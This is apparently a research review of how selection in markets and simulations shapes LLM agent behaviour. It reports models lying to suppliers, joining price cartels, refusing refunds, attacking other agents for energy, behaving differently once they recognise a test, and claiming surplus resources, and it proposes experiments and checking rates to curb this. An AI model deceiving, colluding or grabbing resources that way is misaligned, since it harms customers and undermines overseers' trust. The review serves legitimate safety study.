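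This is a fairly weak form of payoff-biased imitation. If the other user earned 0.1 more, the chance of copying was only 52.5%. Even so, a combination with a steady lead of 0.1 over its only rival would spread from 10% of users to 90% in about 88 generations, and each simulation ran for 2,000. Users also occasionally switched model or attitude at random, which kept any combination from disappearing for good.

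A user who copied someone got the same model and attitude but a different program from the set the models had already written, because people rarely know exactly what strategy an assistant follows. Users therefore inherited a disposition, and strategies outside that set couldn't evolve. This was still selection in the full sense, because some combinations of model and attitude spread by earning more.

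The other two games also set individual gain against group gain. In the public goods game, each agent has one unit per round, which it can keep or contribute. The contributions double, and all agents share the total equally. In the collective risk game, every agent receives two units if at least half the group contributes one unit each, and contributors lose their unit either way.

The table shows the share of users with each combination at the end, averaged over 100 simulations. Welfare is the group's total earnings, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

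| | Public goods, 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Shared resource, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Shared resource, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 13% | 6% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude, selfish | 24% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 5% | 38% |
| Gemini, collective | 17% | 4% | 43% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Gemini, selfish | 27% | 13% | 41% | 16% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT, collective | 9% | 9% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
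| GPT, selfish | 9% | 38% | 2% | 65% | 80% | 29% |
| All collective | 40% | 18% | 56% | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents, and welfare collapsed in all three games. A group in which nobody contributes to the collective risk game scores 24%, so the 23% there isn't a partial success. Zero on that game's scale is the worse case, where the number of contributors is one short of the threshold and they lose their units for nothing.

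If earnings had no effect on copying, about half the users would have collective agents on average. Willis and colleagues varied how strongly earnings affected copying. At a quarter of the main strength, 23–36% of users in groups of 64 had collective agents, depending on the game. At four times the main strength, only 3–6% did. This is good evidence that differences in earnings caused the change.

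### Why larger groups favour selfish strategies

An agent in a large group experiences almost none of the harm or benefit it causes. In the public goods game, a contributor in a group of $n$ gets back $2/n$ of each unit it contributes. That is 50% in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64, so the contributor's net loss is nearly twice as large in the larger group.

In the collective risk game, a contribution helps only if it brings the group up to the threshold. An agent gives up one unit to secure two, so in a single round contributing raises its expected payoff only if the chance of being decisive is above one half. In a group of four with a threshold of two contributors, an agent's contribution is decisive only if exactly one of the other three contributes. If those three contribute independently with the same probability, the chance of this is at most 44%. That is below one half,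 which may explain why collective agents did badly in this game even in small groups. In a group of 64 where each agent contributes half the time, the chance of being decisive is about 10%.

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection also helped collective agents in small groups. If half of all users have collective agents, one in 16 randomly formed groups of four consists entirely of them, and such groups can do very well. An all-collective group of 64 would practically never form. But selfish users draw their companions from the same population, so on average both kinds of user get the same mix of companions. Collective users can therefore gain only if their own agent's behaviour improves their group, which is much easier in a group of four.

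Other agents' reactions strengthen this effect. In the public goods game, the collective programs written by Claude and GPT behave roughly as though they contribute whenever at least one of three others did so in the previous round. One contributor can therefore keep a small group contributing. When Willis and colleagues raised the number of games users play per generation from four to 16, the share of collective agents in small groups hardly changed, even though more games should reduce the effect of luck.

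Selfish instructions didn't always produce greedy behaviour. With the strongest copying, 87% of users in the shared-resource game with groups of four ended up with selfish Gemini agents. Welfare still reached 94%, higher than in the main experiment, because Gemini's programs conserved the stock in small groups whatever their instructions. In groups of 64, even groups made up entirely of Gemini's collective programs reached only about half of the possible welfare. A firm that tested Gemini only in small groups could easily miss this poor performance in large ones.

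When asked for a "collective" strategy in the shared-resource game, all three models unexpectedly wrote programs closer to the selfish ones than to those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A user who asks for a collective strategy might get a fairly greedy one.

In this simulation, users chose every combination and each agent did roughly what its user had asked, yet the population as a whole did badly. This is closer to the harm from obedient agents that Ramsey and Tao describe than to the loss of control that Hendrycks describes. As with deceptive sales agents, users have little reason to discard an agent when the people it harms are strangers.

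The result depends on several simplifications. The agents were anonymous and couldn't talk, punish or build a reputation, and each could choose between only two actions. Users cared only about earnings and could switch models freely. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a guide to risks, not a forecast of what deployed assistants will do.

### Attacks in a world without food

Agents can take from one another without being selected to do so. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple programs compete for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay put, gains 50 from each food source, and dies if it runs out. Agents can also give energy to others nearby, kill them and take what they have, or use 150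 units to reproduce. The prompt listed these actions but didn't set survival or anything else as a goal.

To test behaviour under extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They tested eight models, then repeated the test after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack when called a game |
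|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations exactly match six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o therefore seems to have attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when an extra sentence in the prompt called the setting a game. If that sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 8% of the time. The 0% results are also uncertain with so few trials. A model that attacks 30% of the time would have a 12% chance of not attacking in any of six trials.

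Only GPT-4o attacked more than 80% of the time, although the study's abstract attributes rates that high to "the strongest models". Two other capable models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of six trials, even though it was running out. The differences between models were therefore larger than any tendency they all shared.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's change as a sign that its attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly stopped attacking once it was told it was only playing a game. The change is equally consistent with a model trained on many survival stories continuing whatever kind of story its prompt suggests, because the added sentence suggests a different kind. Neither interpretation explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often under both prompts.

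The experiment involved no selection, so it measures dispositions that the models already had. All the GPT-4o agents started from the same instructions. An agent that killed another gained its victim's remaining energy, but survivors did not pass on their memory or habits to agents in later trials. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to training text, in which people often reason about staying alive. Selection could later act on differences between the models if users chose the ones whose agents lasted longest.

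Another test pitted survival against an assigned task. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure, and in one version the only route led through poison that the prompt said would kill them. GPT-4o carried on with the task in every trial when the route was safe, but in only a third when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried on every time in both versions.

### What scarcity does to fighting and trading

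One might expect scarcity to make agents more aggressive. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied scarcity more gradually, using 16 agents all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents could gather food, move, attack, trade, rest or train on a small grid, and each used up a fixed amount of food per turn. The prompt gave no advice on strategy.

| Food used per turn | Trades | Attacks | Length of game in turns | Survivors |
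|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 1 |

There were fewer attacks as food became scarcer, mainly because agents died sooner and had less time to fight. Attacks made up about 12% of all actions at the lowest food cost and 9% at the highest. Pasichnyk mainly concludes that trade peaks under moderate scarcity, but that peak comes from a single game with 29 trades, and a second game under the same conditions might have had far fewer.

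Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked dozens of times in Pasichnyk's games, while two other Claude models never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's trials. The models and rules differ, so the cause is unclear, but results from one simulated world aren't enough to call a whole family of models peaceful. Pasichnyk's agents also inherited nothing from earlier games, so selection can't explain the differences between games.

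### Simulated businesses

Business simulations come closer to the markets that Hendrycks has in mind. In *Vending-Bench 2*, made by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, sets prices and handles complaints, and its score is the money in its account at the end. The company also runs an Arena version, in which several models operate machines at the same location and can email one another.

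Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both the models' earnings and their conduct. The researchers counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
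| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Lying could get a model a better price in a particular deal. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was really paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. But the model that earned the most, GPT-6 Sol, didn't lie at all. It won three of four Arena games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. It averaged $10,530, while the other two each averaged around $8,000.

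Agreements between the models were also unreliable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier Arena round in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A cartel lets sellers take more from customers, but each member can then take more from the others by undercutting them. The shared-resource game has the same conflict, except that here customers benefit when the sellers' cooperation fails.

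Comparisons within one family of models give mixed evidence on whether misconduct raises earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception that earlier Claude models had shown, and less participation in cartels, but Opus 4.8 also earned less. Users who chose models by earnings alone would have had a reason to stay with a less honest predecessor. Opus 5.5 then stopped participating in cartels and earned less than Opus 5, but it still lied to suppliers. New versions differ in many ways, and nobody has run the same model with and without its misconduct to measure how the misconduct affects earnings.

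Skill may matter more than ruthlessness at present. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. Agents could still earn much more through better purchasing and pricing, so a market that kept the highest earners would mostly select for competence. That could change once the leading agents all run the business equally well and cheating is one of the few ways left to get ahead.

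These results may not carry over to real markets, because some models recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and remembered details from the published description. It suspected that customer complaints were test questions and that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth. An agent that thinks its suppliers are imaginary might treat them better or worse than real ones, just as GPT-4o behaved differently when its world was called a game.

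Andon Labs didn't copy the winners or remove the losers in the Arena, so the models competed without selection, but they differed in ways that selection could act on.

### Gathering more than the task needs

None of these experiments shows language-model agents gathering more resources than their task requires. Vending-Bench can't show this because its task is to make as much money as possible. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced the original version, notes that the benchmark tests the ability to acquire capital, which many dangerous scenarios involve. But an agent with that ability may have no tendency to use it unless asked.

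Willis and colleagues' programs couldn't show it either, since the rules capped what each agent could take in a round and gave it no way to use its earnings. Masumori and Ikegami's agents had no assigned task in most of the experiments, so there is no standard for how much energy they needed. Their behaviour does suggest that models don't always seek more. In a longer simulation with plenty of food and a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4.1-mini agents largely stopped moving once they had ample energy and the limit kept them from reproducing. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, but exploring uses energy, so this isn't evidence of hoarding.

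A direct test would give agents a task with a known cost and more resources than it requires. For example, an experimenter could offer each agent a $100 computing budget for a job that costs $20, then measure its tendency to take more than it needs by recording how much it claims and what it does with any surplus. To find out whether selection favours that tendency, the experimenter would also have to copy agents according to how well they did the job and see whether those that claimed more left more copies.

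Selection could favour such agents because jobs sometimes cost more than expected, and an agent with money in reserve can finish when a more frugal one has to stop. If one job in ten cost $60, an agent that claimed only $20 would fail a tenth of the time. An owner who kept the most reliable agents without looking at their budgets would then be selecting for larger claims, while an owner who charged agents for what they claimed would select against excess. This is similar to the earlier example of two trading agents, where the outcome depended on how much of their wealth they reinvested.

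### From resources to copies

Language-model agents spend resources on reproduction when a simulation offers it. Masumori and Ikegami gave agents running on GPT-4o-mini plenty of food and removed the options to share and attack. The agents reproduced without being told to, though the prompt listed reproduction among a handful of possible actions. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units, while others first built up larger reserves.

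This growth isn't evidence of selection, either, because Masumori and Ikegami don't report whether offspring inherited habits such as reproducing early. They used only GPT-4o-mini for this part because a growing population became too expensive to run. Energy was plentiful in the simulated world, but the researchers' budget limited the number of agents.

Pasichnyk ran one game in which agents could reproduce. They tried 17 times and produced three offspring, and no agent attacked another. Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates removes aggression. But this game also had a smaller grid, a low food cost, fewer turns and a way for agents to communicate, and any of these, or chance, might explain the lack of attacks. Offspring inherited numerical attributes such as strength and speed, averaged from their parents with small changes, but not a strategy, since the same language model made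 every agent's decisions.

The evidence on populations in which gathering resources leads to more copies with inherited behaviour comes from much simpler agents. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, let more than 60,000 agents evolve, each controlled by its own small neural network. The agents had no goal and received no rewards. They reproduced if they found enough food and water, and random mutations altered their offspring's networks. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, explains in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that "agents that are better at gathering resources reproduce more", which spreads their traits.

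This is the clearest case of selection for gathering resources. It follows almost directly from the rules of that world, where resources automatically become offspring. Whether agents also evolved to fight over resources depended on what they could sense. In small worlds, useful behaviours often appeared and then vanished by chance, as expected from drift.

Selection for gathering resources doesn't always favor taking as much as possible. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) evolved thousands of small neural networks in a world where food grew back faster next to other food, so an agent that ate everything around it would leave little to regrow. Agents that travelled constantly and ate whatever they came across ended up coexisting with agents that stayed near a patch of food and ate sparingly.

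The researchers then tested 50 of the evolved agents in smaller worlds. When they allowed reproduction, so that newcomers appeared and competed for the food, the agents ate more at first. Then they slowed down again, spread out and stayed close to food without eating it. Nothing evolved during these tests, so the changes came from agents adjusting within their lifetimes. But the earlier evolution had produced this ability to adjust, including the ability to show restraint.

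Restraint probably fared better here than in the groups of 64, where it nearly disappeared, because Hamon and colleagues' agents lived in one place and their offspring started life beside them. An agent that spared its food was often saving it for itself or its descendants, whereas Willis and colleagues reshuffled the groups for every game. Restraint seems to depend on how many unrelated agents draw on the same patch, not on the size of the whole population. It was still fragile, since the population collapsed in three of the five runs after food and agents had both multiplied too fast.

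Outside simulations, copies cost real money, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested whether agents could earn any. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, selling things like funeral programmes and messages from Santa. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and could create helper agents, but no human was allowed to help.

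All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Claude's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203. Selecting the agents with the best balance would therefore have kept the ones that did the least.

Few new businesses make a profit within 77 hours, so a longer test might end differently. But the agents had everything they would need to pay for copies of themselves, including accounts, cards and helpers, except income. At Astra's rate of loss, $1,000 would last about five weeks.

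## Whether selection or the model's own habits cause the change

Most of the experiments on persuasion and resources can't separate selection from individual adaptation, mutation bias and drift. Pilgrim and colleagues built a simulated market that can, but it is very simple, and its agents only do arithmetic.

### A market for arithmetic

Each run began with 20 agents, all Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market, and a new agent with 1,000 units replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by altering the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

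In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and length didn't matter. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The founders lost units on average in both. In the first market, an agent that is right a fraction $q$ of the time gains an average of $500q - 400$ units per round, so it needs 80% accuracy to break even. The founders averaged 37% and lost about 215 units a round. In the second, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and the founders averaged 309.

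The neutral condition had no money. In each round, a lottery removed two agents and chose the parents of their replacements, and Claude altered the parents' prompts as before.

Nobody told the agents how the market paid them or whether their answers were right, and they kept no memory between rounds. The model that altered the prompts didn't know the rules either. This rules out individual adaptation and any plan to exploit the market. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

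| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with living descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of final agents descended from the most successful founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

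### Why charging for tokens lowered accuracy

Claude usually solves a problem like this by writing out the intermediate steps. The answer to the example is 3,267,187,334, and an agent that skips the steps has to get all ten digits right at once. Among the experiment's 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were right more often, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so the link came from the model rather than from selection.

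Agents with terse prompts lasted longer when tokens cost money, so the market copied them more often. By the last rounds, prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Accuracy was a correlated trait, so it fell along with length even though no rule penalized accuracy. The process hadn't finished by round 25, when the average agent was still writing 160 tokens and losing 60 units a round.

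Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes, because the agents were paid for useless answers. The result fits Ramsey and Tao's argument at least as well, because no agent was trying to gain anything.

### What rewriting did without selection

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%, although agents were chosen at random to be copied. If the rise is real, mutation bias probably caused it. Pilgrim and colleagues asked Claude only to rewrite each prompt "with variation", but its rewrites seem to have encouraged agents to work through problems at greater length.

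The rise in accuracy wasn't statistically significant after correction for 12 tests (p = 0.117, compared with 0.039 before). The test statistic implies that accuracy rose in at least seven of the ten runs. This consistency suggests mutation bias rather than drift, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

The neutral condition shows that a before-and-after comparison can misstate the effect of selection. Where errors cost money, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points, but the neutral populations gained 29 points without selection and ended only 27 points behind. Crediting selection with the whole rise would therefore overstate its effect. Where tokens cost money, accuracy fell by 27 points and ended 57 points below the neutral condition. Rewriting may have raised accuracy while selection lowered it, in which case a before-and-after comparison would understate selection's effect.

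Subtracting the neutral result is only a rough correction. The market that fined errors replaced 0.74 agents per round, less than half as many as the neutral condition. With fewer rewrites, it probably had less mutation bias to subtract, so selection may account for more than 27 of the 57 points. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute both changes in accuracy to selection, and also the shorter answers in the market where tokens cost money. They don't attribute the longer answers in the other market to selection, because the final length didn't differ significantly from that in the neutral condition.

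The lineages provide separate evidence of selection. The market that charged for tokens replaced agents at almost the same rate as the neutral condition. Yet in eight of its ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Some founders evidently had prompts that kept benefiting their descendants.

When one founder takes over, the rest of its prompt can spread with it, just as rivals who copied the furniture shop's whole prompt also copied its false claim. Biologists call this hitchhiking. An experimenter therefore has to check whether the same trait wins in many runs.

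The experiment shows that selection can change language-model agents within 25 rounds, including in ways that had no price attached. It used one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers had adjusted the number of agents, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. The agents couldn't communicate, trade or set prices. They had no customers to persuade and could use their money only to stay in business, so the experiment didn't test selection for persuasion or resource-seeking.

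### What happens when models retell a text

Mutation bias may be quite different in prompts about arithmetic than in sales pitches or news. Researchers have studied ordinary text with a version of the children's game of telephone, in which each model sees only the previous model's text and writes its own version. Every text has exactly one successor, so there is no selection among texts.

In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had groups of ten agents exchange and combine stories for ten generations. The stories became more alike and less like the originals. This happened fastest when every agent could read every other agent's stories.

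*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, all now outdated, on 20 texts written by people, using chains of 50 retellings. Insulting or abusive language almost disappeared within a few steps. Models changed a text's character more when asked to continue it or take inspiration from it than when asked to paraphrase it. This matters for prompts because people who want a new variant usually give the model a lot of freedom.

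To measure the pull of a model's habits, they compared a property of each text, such as its length, at the start of a chain ($x_0$) and at the end ($x_n$). Their method amounts to fitting

$$x_n = x^* + s\,(x_0 - x^*)$$

where $x^*$ is the attractor, the value towards which retelling moves the texts, and $s$ is the share of the original distance from it that remains. If $s$ is near 0, the model's habits determine the result almost completely. If $s$ is near 1, the original text does.

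Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found a very strong attractor for certainty. They wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to extremely assertive, and passed each through 100 chains of 100 retellings by Gemini 3.0 Flash. The certainty scores of all ten texts converged on about 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap between the more hedged half and the more assertive half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, so $s$ is about 0.08.

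The direction of the change therefore depended on the starting point. If sales pitches behave the same way, boastful ones would become more modest and cautious ones bolder, even without selection for honesty or persuasion. An experimenter who started with cautious pitches could easily attribute their growing confidence to competition when it came from the model's habits.

Retelling can also make a text less truthful by removing qualifications. Ghafouri and Ferrara had a 195-word news article containing 26 pieces of information retold 100 times. The final version had about 50 words and kept 34% of those pieces, with most of the loss in the first 20 retellings. The city's name always remained, but hedged statements typically did not survive a single retelling. A prediction that a budget was likely to grow could become an assertion that it would. Readers found the retold texts more credible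 and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

Persuasive arguments had an advantage too. When a text contained four arguments about a policy, on average 25% of the main points remained from those that people tend to find strong, and 14% from the weak ones. The gap was much smaller, or absent, when a text contained only one argument. When a model has to choose what to leave out, it seems to keep what people find convincing.

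The change is selection if we count arguments, because some arguments left more copies than others, but mutation bias if we count texts, because each text left one copy. To find out whether a market selects for persuasive agents, an experimenter has to count agents and treat any changes the rewriting model makes to their arguments as part of copying.

### Why one neutral run isn't enough

Models rewrite things so differently that a neutral condition for one model is a poor guide to another. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to alter a small computer program 300 times in a row and kept every valid version, good or bad. In 87% of the 150 main chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures. It mostly swapped details, such as left for right, and often went back and forth between the same few programs. A conventional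 method that makes random changes produced about 143 structures.

The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced an average of 140 structures when asked for a program with "exploratory modifications", but only 1.7 when asked for one "with a small mutation applied". Under the same set of four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 301, a new one at every step. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and instruction only once in this comparison, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

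The neutral result in the arithmetic market therefore applies only to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with that particular rewriting instruction.

### What the existing experiments can show

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, acknowledge this problem in their donor game, where the most successful half of the agents survive and pass their strategies to newcomers. Claude agents became more generous over the generations, but this may be partly because Claude tends to make a strategy more generous when it rewrites it. The experiment had no neutral condition to rule this out. Ying and colleagues call one of their Bidding Arena settings "Neutral", but the name means only that agents revised their instructions without advice about honesty.

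The main designs differ as follows:

| Experiment | Variation | Heredity | Differential copying | Neutral condition | Real interaction | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues, arithmetic market | Prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Selection can change traits, including unpriced ones |
| Vallinder and Hughes, donor game | Strategies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Populations change, but the cause is uncertain |
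| Willis and colleagues, shared-resource games | Models and attitudes | Yes | Yes | No, but the strength of selection varies | Yes | Selection among ready-made strategies |
| Tang and colleagues, tool descriptions | Descriptions | Through imitation | Sellers imitate popular rivals | No | Yes | How sellers adapt and imitate |
| El and Zou, *Moloch's Bargain* | Pairs of messages | Through training | One round | No | With a simulated audience | What training on winning messages does |
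| Ying and colleagues, Bidding Arena | Models and instructions | No copying between agents | No | No | Yes | Individual adaptation and initial habits |
| Masumori and Ikegami, world without food | Models | Not in the attack tests | No | No | Yes | Initial habits |
| Perez and colleagues and Ghafouri and Ferrara, retelling | Texts | Yes | No | The whole experiment is neutral | Models only pass on text | Mutation bias |

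The study by Willis and colleagues comes closest to meeting every requirement, because its random switches of model or attitude had no built-in bias toward selfishness. But its agents couldn't deceive anyone. None of the experiments with real interaction has a full neutral condition, so none can show that selection makes interacting agents more deceptive or more inclined to gather resources.

### An experiment that could decide the question

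A better test would use a market like Pilgrim and colleagues' and give the agents both customers to persuade and resources to take. Suppose 50 sales agents run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. Each reads a fact sheet about its product and competes with other agents for customers. The product doesn't suit everyone, so an honest agent will sometimes lose a sale. Each agent can also claim up to $100 of computing power for work that needs only $20.

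After each of 25 rounds, a model writes prompts for 50 new agents by altering the parents' prompts, and the new agents replace the old ones. Because every agent is replaced, all conditions have the same number of rewrites, unlike in the arithmetic market. The agents get no feedback and keep no memories, so they can't adapt individually.

The rule for choosing parents would differ between conditions. In the sales market, the agents that sell the most become parents. In the second condition, a watchful owner sees sales, complaints and computing bills, as a real owner might, and has instructions to keep honest and restrained agents. In the third, several owners compete, some watchful and others looking only at sales. The owners whose agents earn the most can run more agents in the next round.

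Every run with selection also needs a neutral twin, which has the same distribution of copies but assigns them to agents at random. If the best-selling agent leaves 12 copies in one round, a randomly chosen agent leaves 12 copies in that round of the twin. Drawing a parent at random for each copy would spread the copies more evenly, so the twin would allow less drift than the run with selection.

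The experimenters would measure deception as the share of an agent's factual statements that its fact sheet contradicts. They would separately count answers that are true but leave out something the customer needs to know, because a watchful owner would be less likely to hear about those. They would measure resource-seeking as the amount an agent claimed above $20, and would record what it did with that money. To measure persuasion, they would test prompts from every round on the same panel of customers who had never dealt with the agents before, including some real people.

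Recording each agent's parent would let researchers apply Price's equation in every round. Suppose 10 of the 50 agents deceive customers, and they leave 12 copies while the honest agents leave 38. With perfect copying, the deceptive share would rise from 20% to 24%. If 15 of the new agents are deceptive, the share is 30%, so selection contributed four percentage points and rewriting contributed six. The neutral twins would show whether rewriting adds as much when success has no effect on copying.

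Even a family tree doesn't prove that agents inherited a trait, so Gong and colleagues recommend testing descendants independently. Experimenters could delete a suspicious sentence from an evolved prompt and see whether the deception stops, then add the sentence to an honest prompt and see whether sales rise. The second test would show whether deception itself increased sales or was only passed on alongside something else that did.

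The three positions lead to different predictions, all relative to the neutral twins:

| | Hendrycks | Boudry and Friederich | Ramsey and Tao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sales count | Deception and excess claims both rise | Deception may rise, but excess claims rise only if they help sales | Deception can rise without any rise in excess claims |
| Watchful owner | Agents that hide deception and excess claims spread | Deception and excess claims both fall | Visible deception falls, but harmful omissions can still spread |
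| Competing owners | Watchful owners lose ground, and both traits rise | Watchful owners hold their ground if customers or regulators punish deception | Customers can suffer more harm even if excess claims don't rise |

These predictions follow from the general arguments, but none of the authors has proposed them for this experiment. Competition between the owners best tests Hendrycks's view, which depends on careful owners losing to careless ones. A rise in deception under a watchful owner who had enough information to recognise it would count against Boudry and Friederich's view. Ramsey and Tao's view would gain support if customers suffered more harm while the agents remained obedient and frugal.

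An additional market, in which agents automatically use any leftover money and computing power to make copies of themselves, would be a useful check on the method. Hendrycks agrees with Boudry and Friederich that such unsupervised copying should favour resource-seeking. If excess claims didn't rise even in this market, the experiment would probably be too short or have too little variation to detect selection for them.

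The number of runs matters because drift can be large. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives a formula for drift in recycled text that also fits this case. If 10% of the agents are deceptive at the start and an ordinary lottery chooses the parents, the deceptive share has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points after one round. After 25 rounds the standard deviation is about 19 points, so a single run could easily show a large rise by chance. With 30 runs per condition and 30 neutral twins, the standard error of the average difference would be about 5 points, and a true difference of 15 points would usually be detectable. The unequal copying in these markets would make drift stronger, so 30 runs might not be enough.

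The three conditions and their twins would require 180 runs, or 225,000 agent-rounds, 15 times as many as in the arithmetic market. The experimenters would then have to repeat the work with several models and rewriting instructions, because some combinations might produce deceptive prompts constantly and others almost never. They could seed each population with a few deceptive and resource-hungry prompts, then check in the neutral runs that rewriting doesn't erase them. If rewriting did erase them, a market without deception would show only that this model removes it, and customers might still reward deception if another model produced it.

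## What makes honesty and restraint succeed

Selection favours exaggeration only while exaggeration pays, and checks and penalties can change that. Suppose an agent that exaggerates leaves 20% more copies than a truthful agent if nobody checks its claim, and 80% fewer if somebody does. If checkers examine a fraction $q$ of claims at random, the exaggerator's average advantage is

$$0.2(1-q) - 0.8q = 0.2 - q$$

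Exaggeration therefore benefits an agent only while checkers examine fewer than one claim in five. In general, the threshold is $g/(g+L)$, where $g$ is the gain from an exaggeration that goes unchecked and $L$ is the loss from one that is caught.

| Gain if nobody checks | Loss if caught | Share of claims to check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 100% (deletion) | 17% |
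| 100% | 100% (deletion) | 50% |
| 900% | 100% (deletion) | 90% |

An agent can't leave fewer than zero copies, so no penalty on a single agent can select against lying more strongly than deletion. If a false claim multiplied an agent's copies by ten, deleting agents caught lying would stop lying from spreading only if checkers examined at least 90% of claims.

One way round this limit is to penalise every agent that uses the same prompt. Suppose 100 agents share a prompt containing a false claim, each makes the claim once, and checkers examine 5% of claims. The checkers have a 99.4% chance of examining at least one of the 100, and the platform can then remove the prompt everywhere. If only ten agents shared the prompt, the chance would be 40%. A false claim therefore becomes easier to catch as more agents share it, provided that somebody can trace which agents do.

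Checkers' mistakes raise the threshold. With the original gain and penalty, checkers who recognise 90% of the false claims they examine and wrongly flag 5% of the true ones need to examine 23% of claims. If they recognise only half of the false claims and wrongly flag a quarter of the true ones, they need to examine two-thirds.

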